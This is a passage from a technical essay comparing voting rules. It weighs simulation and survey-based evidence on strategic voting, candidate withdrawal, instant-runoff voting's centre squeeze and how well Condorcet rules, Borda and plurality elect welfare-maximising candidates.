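Treating resistance to strategic voting as a virtue also assumes that strategic voting does harm. Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher of economics, disputes this with a series of three-candidate simulations. Ranked ballots don't record how strongly voters feel, but a voter's willingness to vote strategically depends on it. A voter whose favourite is trailing switches more readily to a well-liked second choice than to a barely tolerable one. Candidates with broad appeal therefore gain more strategic votes than they lose.

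In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008), 2,001 voters saw noisy polls and voted for whoever offered the greatest expected gain. Plurality elected the best candidate significantly more often when voters were strategic. According to *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022), the largest increase was from about 35% to as much as 95%.

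The starting figure is low because of how Lehtinen built the electorate. The largest improvements come when voters who rank candidate x second like x nearly as much as their favourite, while those who rank y second don't like y much. In the strongest version of this pattern, x is always the best candidate. This advantage comes entirely from how much voters like their second choice, which can affect the result only if they vote strategically. Because the rankings are random, sincere plurality voting, which ignores second choices, elects x only about a third of the time.

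The gain also depends on what the polls measure. If they measure only first choices, voters may abandon a favourite they wrongly think can't win, even for a second choice they barely prefer to their last choice. Plurality did considerably better when the polls also showed how much people liked each candidate. It did very well when voters also refused to switch to a second choice they cared little for.

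In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (2007), Lehtinen found similar but smaller gains under Borda and separated the effects of compromising and burying. Compromising made the best candidate win more often in every version of the electorate, while burying did so only when strength of feeling was closely tied to the voters' rankings. The 100-voter election shows why burying can improve or worsen the result. If A's supporters gave B a utility below about 0.23 instead of 0.5, A would have the higher summed utility, and burying B would improve the result.

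In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015), Lehtinen concludes that strategic voting is typically beneficial. His simulations cover plurality, Borda, approval voting and two parliamentary agendas (Lehtinen, 2007), in which a chamber decides by a sequence of majority votes. They don't include maximin or Schulze, and the finding about burying under Borda is a reason not to assume that his conclusion extends to those two rules.

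Ianovski and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a different setting, where one voter, usually in a panel of ten, knew all the other ballots and manipulated optimally. Across 15 scoring rules and up to 100 candidates, welfare almost always fell. Plurality was one of the few rules under which welfare consistently rose, but it usually remained the worst. Welfare under Borda fell noticeably, but the rule generally still did well. In one and two dimensions, with up to about 12 candidates, it still had the highest Borda welfare of any rule tested.

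The two sets of results are compatible. Ianovski and colleagues measured welfare by places on the ballot, so a manipulator couldn't raise it by revealing how strongly they felt. Their manipulator also acted alone, so nobody on the other side could offset the damage. They cite a model of open primaries by Chen and Yang in which welfare is lowest when only one party's voters are strategic and highest when everyone is. Manipulation can also succeed often and do little damage. Lu and colleagues studied Borda with voters modelled on election data from Dublin West. Manipulators could have a very high chance of changing the result, but they never reduced the sincere voters' welfare by more than 5%. Groups of manipulators succeed most easily when they back a candidate whom many others already like.

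An opportunity for strategic voting is therefore a poor proxy for lost welfare. The resistance score counts opportunities for compromising and burying equally. Under plurality, all the opportunities are for compromising, which often raises welfare. Under maximin, nearly all are for burying, which has a worse record on welfare, although Wolk and colleagues found it unprofitable on average.

### Candidates who withdraw

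IRV's advantage over maximin against strategic voting does not extend to strategic exit by candidates. Green-Armytage measured how often a losing candidate could get a result they preferred by leaving the race. With three candidates in four dimensions, a loser could do this in 9.1% of elections under plurality, 1.5% under IRV and 0.1% under maximin. When a Condorcet rule such as maximin elects a Condorcet winner, a loser's exit cannot change the result, because the winner still beats every remaining candidate.

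This counts in favour of Condorcet-Hare, which combines that protection with at least as much resistance to strategic voters as IRV has. Green-Armytage's *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections* describes four ways to combine the two rules when there are more than three candidates. They can occasionally elect different candidates, but all are relatively hard to manipulate.

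### More than three candidates

The main objection to the claim that good rules differ little is that the study by Green-Armytage and colleagues used three candidates, the smallest number at which the rules can differ. Plurality's shortfall grows with the number of candidates, as Pierczyński and Szufa's elections showed, and adding candidates also gives IRV more chances to eliminate a central one. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* describes a "stark, consistent performance gap" between Condorcet rules and the others. It reports that plurality and IRV scored lower on every measure, but that the Condorcet rules differed minimally from one another. Schulze and maximin are the same rule with three candidates, so the Green-Armytage study provides no evidence for choosing between them.

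Resistance to strategic voting also changes with the number of candidates. The table shows how often voters could manipulate each rule in Green-Armytage's four-dimensional elections. The last three rows count only the simplest strategy, in which everyone who prefers a given challenger to the winner ranks that challenger first and the winner last.

| Candidates | Plurality | IRV | Maximin | Borda |
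|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 3% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 43% | 7% | 33% | 70% |
| 6 | 74% | 19% | 49% | 91% |
| 10, simple plan | 96% | 21% | 59% | 98% |
| 20, simple plan | 100% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 30, simple plan | 100% | 72% | 76% | 100% |

IRV remains the hardest to manipulate, as Green-Armytage and colleagues expected, but its lead over maximin nearly disappears when there are very many candidates. The real difference may be even smaller, because in Green-Armytage's spatial elections the simple plan succeeds in only 64% of the cases where voters could manipulate IRV, compared with 92% for maximin. IRV has little or no lead in one dimension. With six candidates, voters could manipulate IRV in 73% of those elections and maximin in 74%.

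The objection therefore most weakens the claim that IRV is nearly as good for welfare as a Condorcet rule and much safer. It weakens the case for Condorcet-Hare less, because with any number of candidates, Condorcet-Hare is at least as resistant to strategic voting as IRV, and it elects the same candidate as maximin and Schulze whenever there is a Condorcet winner. There was probably a Condorcet winner in at least 97% of Pierczyński and Szufa's two- and three-dimensional elections. With sincere voters in electorates like these, choosing Condorcet-Hare over maximin or Schulze could make very little difference to average welfare, even with 12 candidates.

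## Where instant-runoff voting falls between plurality and the Condorcet rules

Green-Armytage and colleagues found that IRV is among the hardest rules to manipulate, so the case for it would be strong if it lost little welfare when voters are sincere. Estimates of that loss differ widely. In Merrill's simulations, welfare under IRV is mostly between that of plurality and the Condorcet rules, while in Holliday and Pacuit's it is well below that of the Condorcet rules and close to that of plurality. In Merrill's results, the loss depends heavily on how widely the candidates are spread compared with the voters.

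### Two elections on a line

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and rank nearer candidates higher. A candidate at position x is on average 1/4 + (x − 1/2)² away from the voters, so the candidate nearest the middle is best. That candidate is also the Condorcet winner.

In the first election, IRV corrects plurality's mistake.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
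| First places, per 100 voters | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Average distance from voters | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Plurality elects A because B and C split the voters on the right. IRV eliminates C, whose 25 ballots all go to B, and B beats A 60 to 40. A randomly chosen candidate would be at an average distance of 0.337 from the voters, so plurality does slightly worse than picking at random, while IRV elects the best candidate.

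In the second election, the candidates stand closer together.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| First places, per 100 voters | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Average distance from voters | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

B would beat either rival by 60 to 40, but IRV eliminates B first, which voting theorists call a centre squeeze. A and C then tie at 50 each, and whichever wins the tie-break is farther from the voters than a randomly chosen candidate, whose distance averages 0.277. Plurality also elects A or C, so IRV is no improvement here.

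With three candidates, one of whom is a Condorcet winner, IRV elects someone else only when the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-place votes. Otherwise the Condorcet winner reaches the last round and wins it. David McCune and Jennifer Wilson, in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), note that when voters and candidates are placed on a line, the middle candidate often has the fewest first-place votes, even when nearest to the median voter.

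For three candidates placed at random on the uniform line, integrating over all their possible positions shows that IRV misses the Condorcet winner in 7/36 of elections, or about 19%. Its welfare efficiency is 93%, compared with 100% for the Condorcet rules and 70% for plurality. IRV therefore closes a little over three quarters of the gap between plurality and the Condorcet rules. The plurality figure follows from the variance that Tomlinson and colleagues derived.

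### What IRV rules out on a line

Tomlinson and colleagues proved in 2023 a result that limits the squeeze on this line. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV elects someone from that range. They call this range an exclusion zone, because a candidate inside it prevents anyone outside it from winning. The proof depends on what happens during the count to X, the last candidate left in the zone.

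1. Suppose X still has rivals on both sides. They stand below 1/6 and above 5/6, so the nearest two are more than 2/3 apart.
2. X is the first choice of the voters in half the stretch between those two, which is more than a third of the electorate.
3. At least three candidates remain, so somebody else has less than a third, and IRV doesn't eliminate X.
4. Once all the rivals are on one side, X has more than half the first places and wins.

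The zone is too wide to guarantee a good winner. With candidates at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, the middle one gets 33% of the first-place votes and each of the others gets 33.5%, so IRV eliminates the middle one. The winner is 0.359 from the voters on average, whereas a candidate placed at random on the line would be 0.333 away. IRV does prevent candidates near the ends from winning, unless no candidate stands in the zone. If candidates take random positions, the chance of that is 1 in 27 with three candidates and about 1 in 59,000 with ten.

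*Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) compares the exclusion zones of instant-runoff voting with those of the other rules. On a line, a Condorcet rule's smallest zone is a single point, the median, because a candidate there always wins. Plurality's smallest zone on the uniform line is everything except the two endpoints.

Tomlinson and colleagues then prove that IRV loses its protection in two or more dimensions. If voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a box, the only exclusion zone is the whole space. Any zone must contain the centre, because a candidate there wins every two-way race. It must also contain the position of any candidate who can win an IRV race that includes a candidate from the zone. They construct a chain of elections in which a candidate at the centre loses the first, each winner loses the next, and a candidate in a corner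 wins the last. The corner is therefore in the zone, and so is every other position, because a candidate in a corner loses every two-way race.

Condorcet rules still have exclusion zones in a uniform square: by Plott's result, the candidate nearest the centre wins, so every disc around the centre is one. IRV has smaller zones in some irregular spaces. In a test on 56 school friendship networks, where each pupil prefers candidates who are fewer links away, 33 probably had such a zone. But those zones covered 95% of the network on average, so they excluded very few pupils.

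These results concern what IRV can do in some possible election, so a rule without a zone might still elect a central candidate nearly every time. Finding out how often it does requires simulations.

### Merrill's simulations

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, tested seven rules in impartial culture, which he called a random society, and in spatial electorates. For the spatial electorates, he drew voters and candidates from multivariate normal distributions and varied the number of dimensions, the correlation between them, and the relative dispersion of the candidates. A relative dispersion of 1.0 means the candidates' positions vary as much as the voters' do. At 0.5, the candidates' standard deviation is half the voters', so candidates tend to be more moderate. Hayes (1987) reports in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic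 Voting* that the random elections had 25 voters and the spatial ones 201.

The programmer endolith, who transcribed Weber's passages, also reran Merrill's simulations and reports these welfare efficiencies in *Examples*. The spatial elections have two dimensions with a correlation of 0.5.

| Electorate | Rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Plurality | 100 | 83.3 | 75.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
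| | IRV | 100 | 89.0 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| | Black | 100 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| | Borda | 100 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Spatial, dispersion 1.0 | Plurality | 100 | 84.4 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 64.8 | – |
| | IRV | 100 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 90.2 | – |
| | Black | 100 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.8 | – |
| | Borda | 100 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.7 | – |
| Spatial, dispersion 0.5 | Plurality | 100 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 4.0 | −24.7 | – |
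| | IRV | 100 | 70.2 | 55.8 | 46.7 | 34.7 | – |
| | Black | 100 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.1 | – |
| | Borda | 100 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 96.2 | – |

Merrill didn't test maximin or Schulze, so this section uses Black's rule in their place. The substitution makes almost no difference in the spatial elections, because at least 98% of those with five candidates had a Condorcet winner, whom all three rules elect. In impartial culture, where cycles are common, Black's rule probably gives slightly higher social welfare than maximin because it falls back on the Borda score.

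Merrill wrote that instant-runoff voting (IRV) gave "mixed, but generally intermediate results". When candidates are widely spread, it performs much more like Black's rule than like plurality. It does badly when they are moderate. With seven moderate candidates, IRV achieves only about a third of the possible gain over a random pick, and plurality does far worse than a random pick.

A small example shows why the candidates' spread matters so much. Suppose voters follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and three candidates stand at −1, 0 and 1. The middle candidate has 38% of the first places and wins under every rule in the table. If the outer two move to −0.5 and 0.5, the middle candidate's share falls to 20%, and IRV eliminates that candidate first. By moving inward, the outer candidates win about half of the middle candidate's voters and keep all the voters farther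 out than themselves.

The rerun matches Merrill's printed figures more closely in impartial culture than in the spatial elections. Hayes reproduces Merrill's impartial-culture results for plurality and Borda, and all of them are within 1.6 points of the rerun. For the spatial elections, Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* quotes Merrill's results for five candidates, and the table compares them with the rerun's results for the two-dimensional elections above.

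| Rule | Dispersion 1.0, printed | Dispersion 1.0, rerun | Dispersion 0.5, printed | Dispersion 0.5, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 64 | 72 | −1 | 4 |
| IRV | 88 | 92 | 40 | 47 |
| Black | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96 |

The printed figures are four to eight points worse for plurality and IRV, and nearly identical for Black's rule. The rules come in the same order in both sets of figures, and IRV falls sharply in both when the candidates are moderate.

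### How often IRV finds the Condorcet winner

Chamberlin and Cohen had already found the effect of dispersion in 1978, in elections with four candidates and four issues. According to Hayes, they drew each voter's position on the first issue from a normal distribution, then set the position on each later issue by adding random noise to the previous one, so opinions on different issues were correlated. They generated candidates the same way, with low, medium or high variance.

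The next table shows how often each rule elected the Condorcet winner when there was one, according to Accurate Democracy. The first figure in each cell is for 21 voters and the second for 1,000.

| Electorate | Plurality | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 69% / 69% | 92% / 92% |
| Spatial, low dispersion | 59% / 27% | 72% / 32% |
| Spatial, medium dispersion | 53% / 33% | 75% / 60% |
| Spatial, high dispersion | 77% / 70% | 90% / 84% |

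The value of the "low" setting for candidate spread is uncertain, because Hayes gives it as 0.04 and Accurate Democracy as 0.4. Either way, IRV's success rate with 1,000 voters rises from 32% to 84% across the three settings as the candidates spread out.

The number of voters matters much more in the spatial electorates than in impartial culture, probably because 21 voters make a lopsided sample. When the candidates stand close together, the centre of such a sample may lie to one side of all of them, making the Condorcet winner an outer candidate with many first-place votes. With 1,000 voters, the Condorcet winner is usually the middle candidate, who can lose first-place votes to the candidates on either side.

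At low dispersion with 1,000 voters, IRV elects the Condorcet winner barely more often than plurality does, but it is clearly the better rule because of whom it elects when it doesn't elect the Condorcet winner. Chamberlin and Cohen ranked the four candidates by their distance from the centre of the electorate and counted how often each won.

| Rule | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
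| Condorcet | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| IRV | 33% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
| Plurality | 23% | 27% | 12% | 38% |

Plurality elects the farthest candidate more often than any other, while IRV almost never does. Under plurality, a candidate on the edge can win with the most first-place votes while the others split the rest. Under IRV, that candidate must also beat a single opponent, usually a more central one, in the final round. IRV therefore avoids the worst candidate much more reliably than it elects the best one.

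### How often IRV elects the worst candidate

In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson measured that strength directly by simulating 100,000 elections for each of many spatial models, with three candidates and 4,001 voters. In some models, voters and candidates come from a single normal distribution. In others, they come from two camps centred on −1 and 1, of equal size or split 60 to 40. McCune and Wilson also repeated the elections giving each voter a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate, a typical rate in American ranked-choice elections.

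These are the shares of elections in which IRV chose the candidate with the lowest summed utility. Each camp has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Electorate | Complete ballots | 35% rank only one |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, single peak | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| One dimension, equal camps | 0.69% | 9.8% |
| One dimension, 60–40 camps | 3.68% | 3.7% |
| Two dimensions, single peak | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| Two dimensions, equal camps on both | 2.70% | 21.2% |
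| Two dimensions, 60–40 camps on both | 3.59% | 3.9% |

IRV elects the worst of three candidates less than 5% of the time in most of these models, compared with a third of the time for a random pick. The rate passes 20% only where the electorate is deeply divided on both issues and many ballots are incomplete. Incomplete ballots matter because IRV's protection against the worst candidate comes from its last round. When a centrist squeezed between two rivals is eliminated, the centrist's supporters decide between the remaining two and tend to prefer the less extreme one. If a third of those supporters have ranked nobody else, their ballots drop out of the count and the more extreme candidate can win.

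McCune and Wilson also compared IRV with plurality and maximin in two-dimensional electorates with equal camps. Plurality was much more likely to elect the worst candidate. Maximin was generally slightly better than IRV, and substantially better only when the electorate was highly polarised. With incomplete ballots, maximin and IRV both did worse and performed about equally.

IRV and maximin can be nearly equal on this test and still leave voters unequally well off. In a centre squeeze, the second-best of three candidates usually wins, which the test doesn't count as a failure. In the uniform elections on a line with three candidates, IRV elects the second-best 19% of the time and never elects the worst.

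The candidate with the lowest Borda score is often a different person. With complete ballots and equal camps on both dimensions, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 12% of elections. Maximin never does so when there is a Condorcet winner, and there was one in more than 99% of McCune and Wilson's simulated elections. Plurality did well on this measure relative to IRV in polarised electorates. Typically, two candidates shared one camp and the third received all of the other camp's first-place votes. Those votes were enough for the third candidate to win under plurality and to avoid the lowest Borda score.

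### How much of plurality's shortfall IRV removes

The rerun of Merrill's simulations shows how much of plurality's shortfall IRV makes up, where the shortfall is the gap between plurality and Black's rule. In each cell, the first figure is the share of that gap that IRV closes, and the second is the number of percentage points by which IRV still trails Black's rule.

| Candidates | Impartial culture | Spatial, dispersion 1.0 | Spatial, dispersion 0.5 |
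|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% / 3.9 | 76% / 3.0 | 44% / 25.2 |
| 4 | 57% / 7.2 | 78% / 4.4 | 45% / 39.4 |
| 5 | 58% / 9.6 | 78% / 5.6 | 47% / 48.8 |
| 7 | 57% / 13.3 | 77% / 7.6 | 49% / 61.4 |
| 10 | 56% / 17.3 | – | – |

IRV removes nearly the same share of plurality's shortfall however many candidates run. But the shortfall grows with every extra candidate, so the part that remains grows too. In impartial culture, IRV trails Black's rule by about 4 points with three candidates and 17 with ten.

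IRV does better when there are more issue dimensions. With five candidates and four uncorrelated dimensions, it closes about 90% of the gap between plurality and the Condorcet rules at a dispersion of 1.0 and 68% at 0.5, presumably because it is harder for rivals to surround a central candidate. The shares from Merrill's printed figures are somewhat lower than those from the rerun in most of the spatial electorates. Across all the versions with five candidates, Merrill's shares range from 71% to 83% at a dispersion of 1.0 and from 41% to 65% at 0.5.

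We can also use these shares to guess roughly how IRV would have done in Pierczyński and Szufa's experiment, which left it out. Their candidates and voters came from the same distribution, as in Merrill's elections with a dispersion of 1.0. If IRV closed 77% of the gap between plurality and maximin in their two-dimensional elections with ten candidates, its average Borda welfare would be about 606, compared with 524 for plurality and 631 for maximin. Voters would then rank IRV's winner about a quarter of a place lower than maximin's, on average. Merrill used normal distributions and a different measure of welfare, so the true figure could be quite different.

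The dispersion of the candidates may itself depend on the voting rule. Under plurality and IRV, candidates have a reason to move outwards when the field is crowded at the centre, and inwards when it is widely spread. Merrill concluded that ambitious candidates would settle somewhere short of the median under both rules. IRV's worst results, at a dispersion of 0.5, might therefore not last long in an electorate that used IRV. Using survey evidence, *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) finds that the advantage of Condorcet methods over IRV in electing moderates shrinks significantly once the model includes further factors.

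When candidates move outwards, voters also lose welfare in a way that welfare efficiency doesn't measure, because it compares the winner only with the other candidates on the ballot. If a Condorcet rule draws candidates towards the centre and IRV keeps them apart, voters under IRV could end up with a more distant winner even when both rules score 100%.

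## Which simulated electorate resembles real voters

The case for Condorcet rules relies mostly on spatial electorates, where a central candidate tends to be both the Condorcet winner and the best candidate. The theorem supporting positional scoring rules, in its simplest form, assumes that voters are independent and that no candidate is favoured, as in impartial culture. Ballots from real elections can show which model is closer to real voters, at least in how they rank candidates.

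### What impartial culture predicts

In impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to prefer either candidate in a one-to-one contest. With n voters, a candidate's share of the vote in such a contest has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. With 100,000 voters, the standard deviation is 0.16 points, so fewer than one contest in a billion would be as lopsided as 51% to 49%, which counts as close in a public election. First-place votes would also be split almost evenly, with each candidate in a three-candidate race almost always getting between 32.8% and 33.8%.

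The model also predicts majority cycles in about one election in eleven with three candidates and in nearly half of elections with ten, but almost all real elections have a Condorcet winner.

Both errors come from assuming that no candidate is more popular than another. In a large electorate, even a small difference in popularity outweighs chance. If 51% of a population prefers A to B, a majority of a random sample of 100,000 voters will almost certainly prefer A too. Adding voters should therefore make cycles rarer, but in impartial culture it makes them slightly more common. *In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) reports that simulations with three candidates produced a Condorcet winner in 94.7% of elections with three voters and 91.4% with 99.

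### Which models fit real ballots

In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, Tideman and Plassmann (2012) tested twelve statistical models on two sets of three-candidate rankings. One set had 883 trios of candidates from 84 ranked-ballot elections recorded by Britain's Electoral Reform Society. The other had 913 trios from the American National Election Studies between 1970 and 2004, in which respondents rated politicians on a thermometer scale. A spatial model fitted both sets far better than the other eleven models, which included several versions of impartial culture.

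The spatial model places the three candidates on a plane, with voters in a round, bell-shaped cloud. For each pair of candidates, a line halfway between them separates their supporters. The three lines meet at a point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each possible ranking. The probability of each ranking is the share of the cloud in its sector. The model then adds random variation, because voters in a real election don't decide entirely independently.

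The good fit doesn't show that opinion has only two dimensions. Any three points lie on a plane, and a round cloud of points in more dimensions still looks round when projected onto that plane.

Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, used the fitted model to simulate a million elections for each size of electorate. Cycles occurred in 2.8% of elections with 11 voters, 0.5% with 101 and about 0.09% in very large electorates. The next table shows how often each rule failed to elect the Condorcet winner when one existed, alongside earlier estimates from two theoretical models, impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture.

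| Rule | Impartial culture, 25 voters | Fitted model, 21 voters | Impartial anonymous culture, very many voters | Fitted model, a million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20.9% | 9.2% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Borda | 9.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Coombs | 3.7% | 0.8% | – | 0.3% |
| IRV | – | 1.2% | – | 0.3% |

The theoretical models rank the rules in the same order as the fitted model, but their failure rates are much too high. IRV's failure rate in the fitted model is also far below the 19% for three random candidates on a uniform line. This is partly because the fitted triangle's angles average about 60 degrees and seldom differ much from that, so there is rarely a candidate between the other two who loses first-choice votes to both. If real candidates are usually arranged this way, IRV would lose very little welfare compared with a Condorcet rule in three-candidate elections.

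One reason for caution is that many of the trios come from elections with more than three candidates and include people who were never in contention. Another is that Plassmann and Tideman had not found parameters that reproduce real elections with four or more candidates, where the voting rules differ more.

A more basic problem is that ballots can test a model's rankings but not its utilities, since voters with the same rankings could have preferences of quite different strengths. The fitted model places voters in a round cloud, which favours Condorcet rules by construction. The evidence against impartial culture is therefore stronger than the evidence that Condorcet winners maximise welfare. Ballots also don't rule out Pivato's version of the case for scoring rules, which allows some candidates to be much more popular than others.

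### Laslier's four kinds of electorate

Laslier compared voting rules in electorates that represent different ideas of what an election is about. The only Condorcet rule he included was Copeland, which counts each candidate's one-to-one wins.

In his "Rousseauist" electorates, the candidates have a true order of merit and voters disagree only because they make mistakes. In the main version, voters correctly rank two candidates who are adjacent in the true order 60% of the time, and the best and worst of five candidates 87% of the time. In "distributive" electorates, each candidate proposes a way to divide a fixed sum among the voters, who care only about their own shares. The other two kinds are impartial culture and uniform Euclidean electorates.

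These results are for five candidates and 11 voters. The distributive row uses the version in which proposals are about as unequal as real national incomes. The Gini index measures inequality and is zero when everyone gets the same share.

| Electorate | Measure | Plurality | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseauist | Winner's true rank (1 is best) | – | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Impartial culture | How often it elects the Borda winner | 59% | 78% | 100% |
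| Distributive | Gini index of the winning proposal | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One dimension | How often it elects the Condorcet winner | 53% | 100% | 78% |

Plurality does worst wherever Laslier could test it. In the distributive elections it does worse than picking a candidate at random, which gives a Gini index of 0.42, because a candidate can win first-place votes by promising a lot to some voters and very little to the rest.

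The comparison between Copeland and Borda is less informative. Two rows each use one of these rules as the yardstick, so that rule scores 100% by definition. The two rules tie in the distributive elections, and Borda clearly leads only when there is a true order to discover. Borda uses every comparison, including those between distant candidates that voters usually get right, while a Condorcet winner must win even the comparisons that voters find hardest.

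Rousseauist electorates are a plausible model of a committee assessing projects. They are of little use for studying large public elections, because with many independent voters every rule would elect the best candidate with high probability. In the distributive model, only half of the five-candidate elections had a Condorcet winner, and only 3% of those with 15 candidates did. Condorcet winners are much more common in real ballots, so voters can't be treating most elections purely as a fight over shares.

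### Simulations from American surveys

Another way to make a simulation realistic is to base its voters on survey answers. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, by the research organisation Mathematica, used data from the American National Election Studies to simulate more than half a million Senate elections under eight voting rules. It varied party loyalty, polarisation, the type of primary, the number of candidates, and how many candidates voters ranked. It measured whether winners were centrist, representative and preferred by a majority, and how well each rule resisted spoilers, candidates who change the result by running.

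Plurality and IRV came last on every measure, and Copeland was the only rule that spoilers never affected. The Condorcet rules' consistent lead was partly predictable, because a test of majority support favours rules that elect Condorcet winners. The measures of centrism and representation are closer to welfare but don't show how much better off voters are. The model also leaves out strategic voting.

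Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (2024), used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans, to place each state's voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 according to how strongly they identified with a party. Most states had large groups of voters near both ends. They simulated 100,000 elections per state, each with four randomly chosen voters as the candidates, and every voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. IRV winners were typically much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners were, especially in polarised states.

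In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, David McCune and colleagues rebuilt this experiment with 100,001 voters per state and three or four candidates. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative they said they were, because a strong Democrat is not necessarily far to the left. This gave most states three clusters of voters. For a second, more polarised version, they used party identification to move voters out of the middle cluster. Their Condorcet rule was maximin, but Schulze would have given almost the same results because more than 99% of the elections had a Condorcet winner.

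### Short ballots, abstention and uncertainty

McCune and colleagues then made the voters less ideal in several ways.

- **Short ballots.** Voters rank only candidates within a certain distance. The researchers set the distance so that about a third of voters rank just one candidate, as in real American elections. Another version shortens ballots at random.
- **Abstention.** People vote only if there is a candidate within 0.14 of them, which gives a turnout of 60% to 70% with three candidates.
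- **Uncertainty.** Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

With four candidates and the more polarised voters, these were the average distances between the winner and the median voter across all states:

| Voters | Condorcet | IRV | IRV farther by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Short ballots, by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Short ballots, abstention and uncertainty | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

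Short ballots barely affect IRV's winners, but they move the Condorcet winners away from the median until they are almost as far from it as IRV's winners are. An example with 100 voters shows how this can happen.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 41 | A, C, B |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 10 | C, B, A |
| 39 | B, C, A |

C is the centrist and beats A by 59 to 41 and B by 61 to 39, but IRV eliminates C and elects A. Now suppose 25 of A's supporters and 25 of B's rank only their favourite. Without those 50 second choices, C loses to A by 41 to 34 and to B by 39 to 36. A still beats B by 51 to 49, so A is now the Condorcet winner on the ballots and a Condorcet rule also elects A.

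Uncertainty had much less effect, even though it changed about 55% of the ballots in four-candidate elections. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Abstention reduced the gap in some states but not in others.

McCune and colleagues conclude that the difference between Condorcet rules and IRV largely disappears with realistic voters. Their four-candidate results support this better than their three-candidate results. The next table gives the three-candidate averages in four states, again with the more polarised voters. "Realistic" means that the simulation combines short ballots, abstention and uncertainty.

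| State | Condorcet, ideal | IRV, ideal | Gap | Condorcet, realistic | IRV, realistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0.118 | 0.134 | 14% | 0.151 | 0.165 | 9% |
| California | 0.112 | 0.129 | 15% | 0.151 | 0.155 | 3% |
| Michigan | 0.158 | 0.184 | 16% | 0.217 | 0.258 | 19% |
| South Carolina | 0.132 | 0.156 | 18% | 0.195 | 0.219 | 12% |

The gap nearly closes in California but grows slightly in Michigan, where abstention moves IRV's winners farther from the median than it moves the Condorcet winners.

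Voters might rank more candidates if a Condorcet rule made second choices more important. McCune and colleagues doubt this, and point out that candidates could have a reason to discourage full rankings. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but had the fewest first-place votes, and Mary Peltola won under IRV. If about 8,500 more of Sarah Palin's supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner instead of Begich. Palin did ask her supporters to rank no one else, but only 36% did.

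The realistic version, a spatial electorate, also gives some support to scoring rules. With four candidates and polarised voters, Borda winners were on average the closest to the median in 21 states, Bucklin winners in 29 and IRV winners in one, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Condorcet winners were not the closest in any state.

### Why distance from the median isn't welfare

A winner farther from the median voter doesn't always leave voters much worse off. If the winner moves to the right, they get closer to everyone on their right and farther from everyone on their left. As long as these two groups are about equal in size, the total distance hardly changes.

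Suppose a candidate moves from 0, the centre of the line, to 0.2. If voters are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, their average distance from the candidate rises 16%, from 0.25 to 0.29. If half the voters are instead spread evenly between −0.5 and −0.3 and the other half between 0.3 and 0.5, the average distance stays at 0.4 because the candidate moves 0.2 closer to one half and 0.2 further from the other.

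With ideal voters, McCune and colleagues found the widest gaps between IRV and Condorcet rules in states where opinion was spread out and evenly balanced. If loss equals distance, a given distance from the median probably reduces welfare least in these same states. If loss equals squared distance, the reduction is larger, and average loss rises by 24% in the example with two camps. We therefore can't infer the size of the welfare gap from a 41% gap in distance from the median.

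In one simulated version of Michigan with four candidates and realistic voters, IRV and the Condorcet rule had nearly the same average distance but elected different people in about 35% of elections. IRV more often chose moderates on the left or in the middle, and the Condorcet rule chose more on the right.

### Dimensions, polarisation and the number of candidates

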